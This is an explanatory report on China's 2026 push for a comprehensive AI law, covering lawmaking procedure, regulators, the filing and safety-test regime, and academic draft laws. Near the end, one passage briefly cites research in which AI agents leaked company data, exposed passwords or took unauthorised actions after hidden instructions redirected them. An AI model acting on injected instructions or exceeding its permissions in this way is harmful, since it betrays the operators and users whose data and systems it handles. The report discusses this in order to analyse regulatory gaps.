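# China's November 2026 plan to speed up AI safety legislation

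## Who makes AI rules in China

Wang Ruomeng is a deputy director-general at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Chinese government's economic planning agency, where he works in the department for innovation and high technology. Asked about the opportunities and dangers of AI at a press conference on 3 November 2026, he said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. He also promised regulatory sandboxes, periodic review of the rules, and a push for companies to disclose safety risks and incidents.

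His remarks did not change any law. The financial news group Caixin (财新网) noted in its report on them, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), that China still had no single national statute on AI.

Lifecycle standards are safety requirements for every stage of an AI system, from data and training to deployment and use. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms test a product under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. Wang spoke of both, according to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), a long account of his answer by a newspaper reporter at the event. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The phrase came from press commentary, not from Wang's reported answer. One example, 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), linked the plan to recent incidents at American AI companies.

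### The ranks of Chinese rules

How much a Chinese document on AI binds a company depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how China makes laws, sets the order of precedence. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, the administrative regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet), and then the rules of individual ministries. Provinces and larger cities also pass regulations, but national laws and State Council regulations override them.

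Only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass laws. The full congress makes the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and the Standing Committee makes most of the others. Only a law can define a crime, restrict personal freedom or expropriate private property, so a ministry could not introduce prison terms for reckless AI developers through its own rules. Among existing laws, the closest example for AI is the Data Security Law of 2021. *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the Beijing lawyer Ding (2025), lists it with the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the statutes that support AI regulation without targeting AI directly.

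The State Council issues administrative regulations, signed by the premier, either to carry out a law or on matters within its own constitutional powers. The legislature can also authorise it to regulate some areas that would otherwise need a law, normally for no more than five years. The legislature can then turn the tested regulation into a statute. The nearest AI example is a regulation on drone flights, which does not cover AI models in general. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng mentioned it at a press conference covered in 环球网's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

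Most of the rules that AI companies deal with day to day are departmental rules, which ministries, commissions and similar agencies issue within their own fields. The best known are the 2023 provisional measures on generative AI services. Through these rules, a department may not add to the duties of companies or citizens, or reduce their rights, unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds to do so. This limit is a practical reason to want a comprehensive AI law, which could supply the grounds that agencies now have to find in statutes about data and network security.

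National standards fall outside this ranking. Mandatory standards have numbers that begin with GB, such as GB 45438-2025 on labeling AI-generated content. Recommended standards begin with GB/T, such as GB/T 45654-2025 on the basic security of generative AI services. According to Ding, that standard covers vetting training data, separating training systems from those that serve users, and quickly repairing vulnerabilities. A company may lawfully depart from a recommended standard, but the standard can have practical force if regulators use it to assess products. Wang did not say whether his lifecycle standards would be mandatory or recommended.

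Policy documents do not bind companies directly. The State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, set a goal of more than 90 per cent penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Ministries and local governments have to work towards such goals, which affect companies through funding, pilot projects and later rules. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, guides policy in much the same way. Wang's remarks carry less formal weight than either document because they are one official's account of what the government intends.

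A comprehensive AI law would override any regulation or ministry rule that contradicted it. The Standing Committee can annul a State Council regulation that conflicts with a law, and the State Council can change or annul an inappropriate ministry rule. Passing the law would also start a new round of drafting. When a law instructs an agency to write a supporting regulation, the agency normally must do so within one year of the law taking effect.

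### How a bill becomes a law

Lawmaking begins with the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan, which it supplements with yearly plans, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. The Committee's Council of Chairpersons, the leadership group that also controls the agenda, approves the plans and can revise them midway. It approved the 2026 plan in principle in December 2025 and amended it in April 2026, according to the text published by the Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026). The State Council has its own yearly plan, which must fit with the legislature's. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that both 2026 plans were released on 11 May. The State Council's plan includes faster work on a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

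Next, a lead drafter prepares a text, which can take years. The drafter is most often an agency under the State Council, a special committee of the NPC, or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff of more than 200 people. The choice of drafter for the AI law is open, because the Legislation Law allows the legislature's own bodies to organise the drafting of a law "of a comprehensive or fundamental nature", and Wang described the planned law in almost the same words without naming a drafter.

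If a ministry or commission writes the draft, the Ministry of Justice reviews it for the State Council. The Legislation Law sets out this review for administrative regulations, and government bills go through a similar process. The drafting body submits its text, an explanation and a record of the main disagreements, and the justice ministry returns a revised draft with a report. The government sometimes invites public comment at this point. The State Council then approves the bill and submits it to the Standing Committee.

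Only a few bodies can submit bills to the NPC Standing Committee. They include the State Council, the Council of Chairpersons, the Central Military Commission, the National Commission of Supervision, the supreme court and procuratorate, the NPC's special committees, and any ten members of the Standing Committee acting together. A single ministry or commission of the State Council, such as the NDRC, cannot submit one. The Council of Chairpersons can delay a State Council bill by sending it to a committee first or advising the State Council to rework it.

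The Standing Committee has about 170 members and usually meets near the end of every even-numbered month. It normally gives a bill three readings, each at a separate session. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in small groups. Before the second and third, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text in response to comments and reports its changes. Two readings are enough if the main parties broadly agree, and one is enough if the bill is narrow or the matter is an emergency. After a session, the legislature publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. Passing the bill requires votes from a majority of all members, including those absent. The president then signs an order promulgating the law and cannot veto it.

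The Standing Committee very rarely votes down a bill. NPC Observer counts one bill in its history that failed to win a majority and four others that the committee shelved indefinitely. Bills change between readings, sometimes substantially, but on major issues the committee seeks instructions from the Communist Party leadership and is unlikely to depart from them. The ministries and the Party leadership are therefore more likely than a Standing Committee vote to decide whether China gets an AI law and how strict it is.

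Under the three-reading procedure, a bill typically passes 6 to 14 months after its first reading. The average was about 10 months across 51 bills in the legislature's previous five-year term. NPC Observer's legislative histories of the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Promoting the Private Economy show how much the time varies between bills.

| Law | Main drafters | First reading | Passed | Interval |
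|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Legislative Affairs Commission | June 2020 | 10 June 2021 | over 11 months |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Legislative Affairs Commission and the Party's cyberspace office | October 2020 | 20 August 2021 | about 10 months |
| Private Economy Promotion Law | Ministry of Justice, NDRC and Legislative Affairs Commission | December 2024 | 30 April 2025 | about 4 months |

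These intervals leave out the years before a first reading, which make a law's inclusion in a plan a poor guide to its timing. The Data Security Law entered the five-year plan in September 2018 (Conventus Law, 2021) and waited longer for its first reading than the Standing Committee then spent reviewing it. The personal information law had a history of more than 15 years, including an earlier failed attempt, according to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

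The private economy law, by contrast, was never on a five-year plan. China Daily (2024) dates the start of official drafting to February 2024, and the law passed 14 months later. Of the three laws, it is also the best precedent for an NDRC role, because the commission helped write it and the State Council submitted it. But it was meant to promote private business, and a law that imposes safety duties on AI companies and divides power among their regulators may take longer to agree on. At the average pace, an AI bill that reached the Standing Committee in late December 2026 would pass around October 2027.

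### The agencies and their parts

No single ministry is in charge of AI. Ding lists eight branches of government with oversight powers over generative AI services alone, including those for education, public security and broadcasting, and calls the arrangement fragmented.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over companies that offer AI to the public. It is the main regulator of online services and runs the filing system, which requires certain AI services to register and complete a security assessment before launch. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, and provincial and central officials then check the documents and run technical tests. The CAC also has experience with statutes, since it is the same organisation, under another name, as the Party's cyberspace office, which helped to draft the personal information law.

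The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises the technology industry and receives reports of software vulnerabilities. It also controls entry to the market for some products that use AI. A car has to be listed in the ministry's catalogue before anyone can sell or register it. Ding wrote in December 2025 that driverless cars could not be listed because China had no unified mandatory technical standards for them.

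The Ministry of Justice is the State Council's legal department. It reviews other agencies' drafts, organises the drafting of important bills, and manages the State Council's legislative plan. Wu Zeng said that from 2021 to 2025 the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she included AI among the ministry's own tasks.

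The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, is not on Ding's list. Its interest in AI concerns espionage and leaks of secrets, and it issues public warnings about both. It does not license AI products or handle their filings.

The NDRC came to the subject through economic policy. It drafts the annual national development plan and presents it to the legislature on the State Council's behalf, as it did in March 2026 with *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (国家发展改革委, 2026). It also has a leading role in AI Plus. *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (韩, 2026) reports that at the same November press conference, Wang described plans to use AI in mining, high-altitude work and disaster relief, to build national test bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, and to write detailed plans for major industries. The press conference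 was the session on new sources of growth in a series about the five-year plan; a separate session was to cover security.

For a planner with that programme, safety law is partly a way to get AI adopted. Hospitals and power companies are slow to install systems when they do not know which rules apply or who is responsible for a failure, and a serious accident could set back a whole sector. In July 2026 Wang had already listed legislation and safety last among five lines of AI work, after innovation, application, cooperation within the industry and international openness, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). He named data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information as dangers, and said AI must remain under human control.

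The NDRC can study the problem, help write a bill and press other ministries to agree to it. It can also issue departmental rules in its own field, and Wang said the commission would support building sandboxes. It cannot enact a comprehensive AI law, or even put one before the Standing Committee without the State Council.

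## Rules for particular services, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, China regulated AI one service at a time. The CAC led each round and other ministries co-signed. Newer rules added to the older ones instead of replacing them, so a companion chatbot can fall under all five sets of rules at once.

### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The CAC and three other agencies issued the first set of rules on 31 December 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. It covers companies that use algorithms to choose, rank, filter or push online information to people in mainland China, including news feeds, short-video apps, search engines and online shops. The law firm Han Kun lists the main duties in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, explain the basic logic behind them and offer a mode for minors. They may not use a customer's preferences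 or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices.

The law professor Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China regulated AI early mainly for fear of losing control over public discussion. She gives the example of Toutiao, a news app that Chinese app stores temporarily removed in April 2018 for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that recommended videos by popularity and user preference, regardless of whether they were true or suitable.

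That fear explains the duty repeated in every later set of rules. A service with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly one that could sway opinion or help people organise, must file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. The 2022 rules set the filing deadline at ten working days after launch, so filing was at first a registration rather than a permit.

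Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, followed in January 2023. They cover services that generate or alter text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and the companies that supply the underlying technology. Both must file. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study of the filing system by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products. Providers must also verify users' identities and label synthetic content that could mislead the public.

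### The generative AI rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the CAC published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. The Chinese central government published the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), three months later, and it took effect on 15 August. Seven agencies, including the NDRC, signed it.

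The final text was much less strict than the draft. It requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, whereas the draft would have required them to ensure that the content was true and accurate. Zhang describes this as a move from strict liability towards negligence. The final text also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, its ban on profiling users, and its fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the rules, but the final text lets providers start with a warning or limit some functions.

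The largest change was to the scope of the measures, which apply only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank that builds a model for its own staff, or a laboratory that trains one purely for research, does not have to file it under these rules.

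When training models, providers within the scope must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also give data labelers clear rules and check samples of their work. Once a service is running, they must protect users' inputs, keep minors from becoming dependent on it, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. Inspectors can require them to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

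### Filing and the security assessment

Like the algorithm rules, Article 17 of the measures requires filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Bit Wise found that in practice regulators apply this test to nearly all generative AI products open to the public, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. Some people in the industry said regulators had also applied it to products meant only for businesses.

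A company normally has to complete two filings: an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the algorithm filing was largely a formality and the generative AI filing was much harder. For the generative AI filing, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If they dislike the results, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

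The detailed tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is meant to support filing as well as testing. Some of the companies that have to meet it, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

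The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight involve political content or content that is illegal in general, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine or finance.

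| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords or software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
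| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row keeps a company from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as on gender, age and health.

The main test also gives the most weight to political content and discrimination. Its question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in those two groups, which also cover general illegality, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that acts outside its operator's control.

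### A chatbot from training to launch

Suppose a company wants to launch a general chatbot in Chinese. Before collecting text from a website, it samples 1,000 pages and finds illegal or harmful material on 60 of them. It may not collect from the site, because 6 per cent is above the standard's limit of 5 per cent. A sample of the same size from a second site contains 30 such pages, so the company may use that site. It collects the text, samples it again and filters all of it. In a hand check of 4,000 items, at least 3,840 must then be acceptable.

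The company trains the model and fine-tunes it on examples written to make its answers safer. A reviewer must approve each example. For several months only employees use the model, and during that time the company does not have to make a generative AI filing with the CAC.

The company then decides to open the chatbot to the public and runs the output tests. At most 100 of 1,000 answers may contain any of the 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. It refuses 40 of the permitted ones, mostly on modern history, so the company retrains it to answer them and runs the test again.

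The company then makes its algorithm filing and sends the provincial cyberspace office the generative AI documents and several test accounts. The officials test the model with their own questions and object to some of the answers, and the company fine-tunes the model again. The company can launch the chatbot once the filing is complete. It must display the model's name and filing number prominently. It must also monitor the service, update its keyword list weekly and its test questions monthly, and repeat its internal assessment after any important update to the model.

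An app that calls a filed model directly, such as a travel app built by another firm, needs only a registration with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). It does not publish stalled applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

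### How strict the rules are

Zhang argues that the generative AI measures and similar local laws do little to protect the Chinese public and mainly signal support for the industry. Much of the 2023 text repeats existing law. For example, it forbids providers from infringing intellectual property when they train a model but does not define infringement.

In Zhang's account, the signal mattered because investors were nervous. A campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022 had wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value, and the economy was slowing. The CAC's strict draft made further crackdowns seem likely. By softening it after negotiations with other agencies, the government showed that the supporters of AI development had won. Chinese regulators and courts follow such signals, so Zhang expected them to enforce the measures leniently. She warned that this could leave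 regulation too far behind the technology and lead to accidents.

By contrast, Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, as saying that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise's interviews support this, indicating that officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline. However, the interviews date from spring 2024, and the lawyers contradicted each other on some details, including whether provincial offices do the testing themselves.

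Both accounts can be right about different parts of the rules. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the officials' tests centre on content. A company may face demanding tests of what its chatbot writes about Chinese politics but light enforcement on copyright or consumer harm. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether companies rushing to release new models will heed the standard's detailed requirements. Zhang's article predates the rules on labelling and companion services, which address deception and psychological harm more directly.

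### Labels and companions

The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. They require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is something people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it.

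The duties extend beyond the companies that generate the content. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell users when content is or probably is AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check the apps' labelling. Users must declare AI-generated material when they post it, and no one may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may leave off the explicit label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for adding it, but must then keep records for at least six months.

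The companion rules of April 2026 apply only to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services fall outside the rules if they do not offer such interaction. The CAC and four other agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July.

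Minors get the strongest protection. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see usage summaries and block particular characters. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists these protections for users of all ages: a ban on emotional manipulation, a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a conversation. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

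Providers must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the report to the provincial cyberspace office, and app stores must check the assessment before listing the app. Providers are responsible for safety throughout the service's "life cycle", which the rules define as deployment, operation, upgrades and termination. The lifecycle standards that Wang promised in November would start earlier, with data and training.

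### Penalties and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Most of the rules rely on older statutes for their penalties.

| Rules | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Warning; in serious cases, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Penalties under other laws and regulations, heavier if the consequences are serious |
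| Generative AI | August 2023 | Penalties under other laws and regulations; if they are silent, a warning and, in serious cases, suspension of the service |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Penalties under other laws, regulations and rules |
| Companion services | July 2026 | Penalties under other laws; if they are silent, a warning, then closure and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan for harm to life or health |

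The maximum fine under the companion rules is about 30,000 US dollars, which is very little for a large technology company. The agencies could not have set it much higher, because in 2021 the State Council capped the fines that ministries can create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation harms people's life, health or financial security. Larger fines require a State Council regulation or a law. A ministry's real power over a large AI company is to delay a launch or suspend a service.

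The Standing Committee raised some of those fines when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the most serious breaches of that law have carried fines of up to 10 million yuan. The change affects AI companies because the generative AI measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

The amendment also added AI to the law for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives later rules a clearer statutory basis but does not require companies to test, file or report anything.

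### The AI law that did not arrive

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law in its yearly legislative plan, among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. It listed the draft again in its 2024 plan but did not submit it in either year. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI.

Wang Hongyu explained the caution in a 2024 speech. He headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which was organising research for a possible AI law. His office wanted a "tolerant, cautious and gradual" approach and more time to build agreement, according to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). He preferred "small, flexible, and fast" legislation on specific problems to a general act like the European Union's. He suggested that existing laws or court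 interpretations could settle some questions, including whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.

Company leaders made a similar case. They said that development should come before regulation, pointing to American restrictions on advanced chips and to China's lag behind its US rivals. They thought the CAC's rules and the laws on data, privacy and network security were enough. Academic groups had by then proposed frameworks for an AI law, but the government had endorsed none.

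In April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, gave a similar answer at a forum in Beijing. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), he saw a need to regulate AI but no urgent need for a comprehensive law, and was reluctant to borrow the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk.

The officials' reasons fit Zhang's view that the government put growth first. The officials also had a practical argument, since agencies can revise their own rules much faster than the legislature can pass a statute. China issued its generative AI measures within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

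### What the rules leave out

Because the rules apply to services, they largely do not cover a powerful model that the mainland public cannot use. A company could run such a model internally to write software or do research, or offer it only abroad, without filing it under the generative AI measures. Bit Wise suggested that the stricter requirements for public products might push some companies to sell to businesses or launch overseas first. The measures also do not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that offers such a model to the public has to file, but the measures do not make clear what obligations the original developer has if it only publishes the weights.

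The rules also cover little of the development stage. The generative AI measures regulate training data, and the national standard adds checks for hidden backdoors and security flaws. Both apply to companies that provide services to the public, and officials examine a product when it is nearly ready. No developer has to notify the CAC before training a very large model, or test the model for dangerous abilities before employees start to use it. Ethics rules from the spring of 2026 narrow this gap. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and certain high-risk projects that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. The organisation's own committee conducts most of the reviews.

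The older rules are poorly suited to agents, which plan tasks and use other software with little human help. Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that those rules focused on content, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on agents. She describes security research in which agents leaked company data or exposed passwords, and attacks in which hidden instructions led them to take unauthorised actions. China introduced a measure on agents in July 2026, alongside those on ethics and companions. But the pass marks for public chatbots are still based on the number of unsafe answers, so a model could meet them all without anyone testing how it behaves when it can send emails, run code or spend money.

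## The return of a comprehensive AI law in 2026

The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for "comprehensive" AI legislation, a firmer promise than the council had made in 2025. Over the next few months, officials at the Ministry of Justice and the NDRC said that the work would speed up.

### What officials promised from March to July

Justice Minister He Rong said on 12 March, as the NPC's annual session ended, that China would accelerate research on legislation about AI and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). She promised regulations on airspace management within the year but gave no deadline for AI legislation.

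The two legislative plans published on 11 May went further. Under the State Council's plan, the government will "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes this wording and a second task, which is to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security, supply chains and important uses of AI. The State Council therefore planned a general law and narrower ones at the same time.

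The Standing Committee's plan is more cautious. Under it, "the relevant parties" are to lose no time in research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review depending on the circumstances. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that this makes AI a preparatory item. Preparatory items rank below the bills the committee expects to review during the year.

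On 27 May, Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng said her ministry would "speed up legislation" to support AI, MLex reported. The Chinese outlet 环球网 kept the word "research" in its headline on her remarks, which makes them closer to the minister's remarks in March than the English version suggests.

Wang Ruomeng set out his five lines of AI work in Shanghai in early July. Under the fifth, on safety and control, he promised to "accelerate" legislation "in the field of AI", according to the news agency Cailian Press (财联社, 2026). This wording could mean one statute, several, or a mixture of laws and regulations.

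On 31 July, Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman and head of its policy research office, was more specific, saying that the commission would speed up "the legislative process" of the AI Law (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026). The technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026) put the law's name in the punctuation marks that Chinese uses for the titles of laws. Jiang also called for a system of technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Also in July, the Communist Party's Politburo called for improvements to AI governance, according to a July digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德, 2026).

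| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Action promised | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | Accelerate research | Legislation on AI |
| 11 May | State Council plan | Accelerate | Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May | Standing Committee plan | Research and draft promptly; review depending on circumstances | Legislative projects on the healthy development of AI |
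| 27 May | Wu Zeng, vice justice minister | Speed up | Legislation to support the healthy development of AI |
| Early July | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | Accelerate | Legislation in the field of AI |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, NDRC | Speed up the legislative process | The AI Law |

The commitment became firmer between March and May, when the cabinet put comprehensive legislation into a formal plan. Wu and Wang then largely repeated it. Jiang used the firmest wording, since a named law with a legislative process sounds like a stronger commitment than a subject of study. But he was speaking for a commission that cannot submit a bill, and the Standing Committee did not change its listing to match.

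Even he promised less than the State Council had in its unfulfilled plans of 2023 and 2024, which listed a draft law. None of the six statements in 2026 named a drafter or gave a date for a first reading.

### Three drafts by scholars

The officials also said very little about what the law would contain. The most detailed proposals come from academics, who have published at least three full drafts. None is an official bill, and the government is free to ignore them.

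A CASS research group released the oldest, the Model Law, in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a full English translation. The group issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 was circulating in 2024. The details below come from version 1.0.

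The Scholars' Draft dates from March 2024. Its drafters included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the text in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes presented the newest draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (红星新闻, 2026) reports that the draft has 99 articles in eight chapters, down from an initial 174. The team worked on it for almost six months, visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries. It calls the text version 1.0 and plans further versions.

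### Scope and the choice of regulator

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft both cover the development, provision and use of AI in China, as well as activities abroad that affect Chinese security, public interests or rights. Both are much broader than the 2023 generative AI measures. Under the Model Law, a company that sells AI only to other businesses would count as a provider, and a laboratory that trained a model for internal use would count as a developer. The Zhejiang draft also covers a system from research and development through testing, deployment, operation, updates and withdrawal.

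The Model Law would put a single National AI Office in charge of AI. The office would issue permits, organise standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. Other ministries would keep their own fields but would have to cooperate with it. That would be a large change for the CAC. The Scholars' Draft avoids the dispute over which agency would have authority by referring only to "main oversight departments" for AI.

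### Permits, risk classes and fit

The Model Law uses a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. The National AI Office would draw up the list based on how important an AI system is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered or stole it. A company would need the permit before it began research, so officials would learn of a listed project before training rather than shortly before launch.

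To get a permit, the company would have to be established in China and have a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need safety staff, an ethics review system, controls on the technology and an emergency plan. The office would take up to ten working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten days. If an improvement to the technology or a new group of users changed the risk, the company would have to apply again.

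Anything not on the list would need only a filing, within ten working days of launch. For an ordinary chatbot, this could be lighter than the present system, in which officials test the product before launch. The Model Law would be stricter in practice if the list were longer, and it leaves the length to the regulator.

The Scholars' Draft instead singles out "critical AI" for special supervision. Many of its other provisions promote the industry, with sections on computing power, public data, training, tax credits and insurance.

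The Zhejiang draft grades a system on three scales and checks whether the results match. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes behind the draft, told Red Star News that the risk comes from a mismatch between the scales rather than from how powerful the system is.

| Scale | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Autonomy, access to tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
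| Cognitive maturity | Accuracy, robustness, handling of errors, security, human takeover, limits on behaviour | Basic, moderate, fairly high, highly controlled |
| Task | Rights at stake, likely harm, number of people affected, whether the result is reversible | Low, ordinary or high impact |

Sun used medical imaging as an example. An AI system can examine many scans quickly, but its reasoning about rare and difficult diseases may be weak. A hospital that left those cases entirely to the system would create a mismatch. Sun preferred that the hospital give the system simpler work rather than scrap it. The draft presumes a high impact for any task involving life or health, and for tasks in education, employment, policing and public safety. It bans some uses regardless of the task's grade.

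Of the three approaches, this one deals most directly with agents. Its capability scale covers the tools an agent can use and how long it can run unattended, which the tests for public chatbots do not. But the approach would be hard to administer. The three scales allow 48 combinations, and Sun said the team still had to specify how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap makes a system unfit. A fit assessment also applies to only one version, one purpose and one setting, so a company would have to reassess its system after each important change.

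### Developers' duties, incidents and sandboxes

Under the Model Law, every developer would have to manage risks from design and data collection through training and testing. Developers and providers would have to test a system's security before putting it into use, and both would remain responsible for its safe operation throughout its life. Providers of listed products would also have to make sure that people could intervene or take over at any time.

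Developers of foundation models, large models that other companies build on, would have extra duties. They would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. They would also have to publish a social responsibility report every year and stop serving companies that seriously broke the law using their models. China's current service rules do not require outside supervision of developers.

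The Scholars' Draft would have developers and providers assess and explain safety risks and arrange human supervision and audits. It covers users' rights in more detail. If an AI decision could significantly affect someone, that person may ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have a human take part in a new one.

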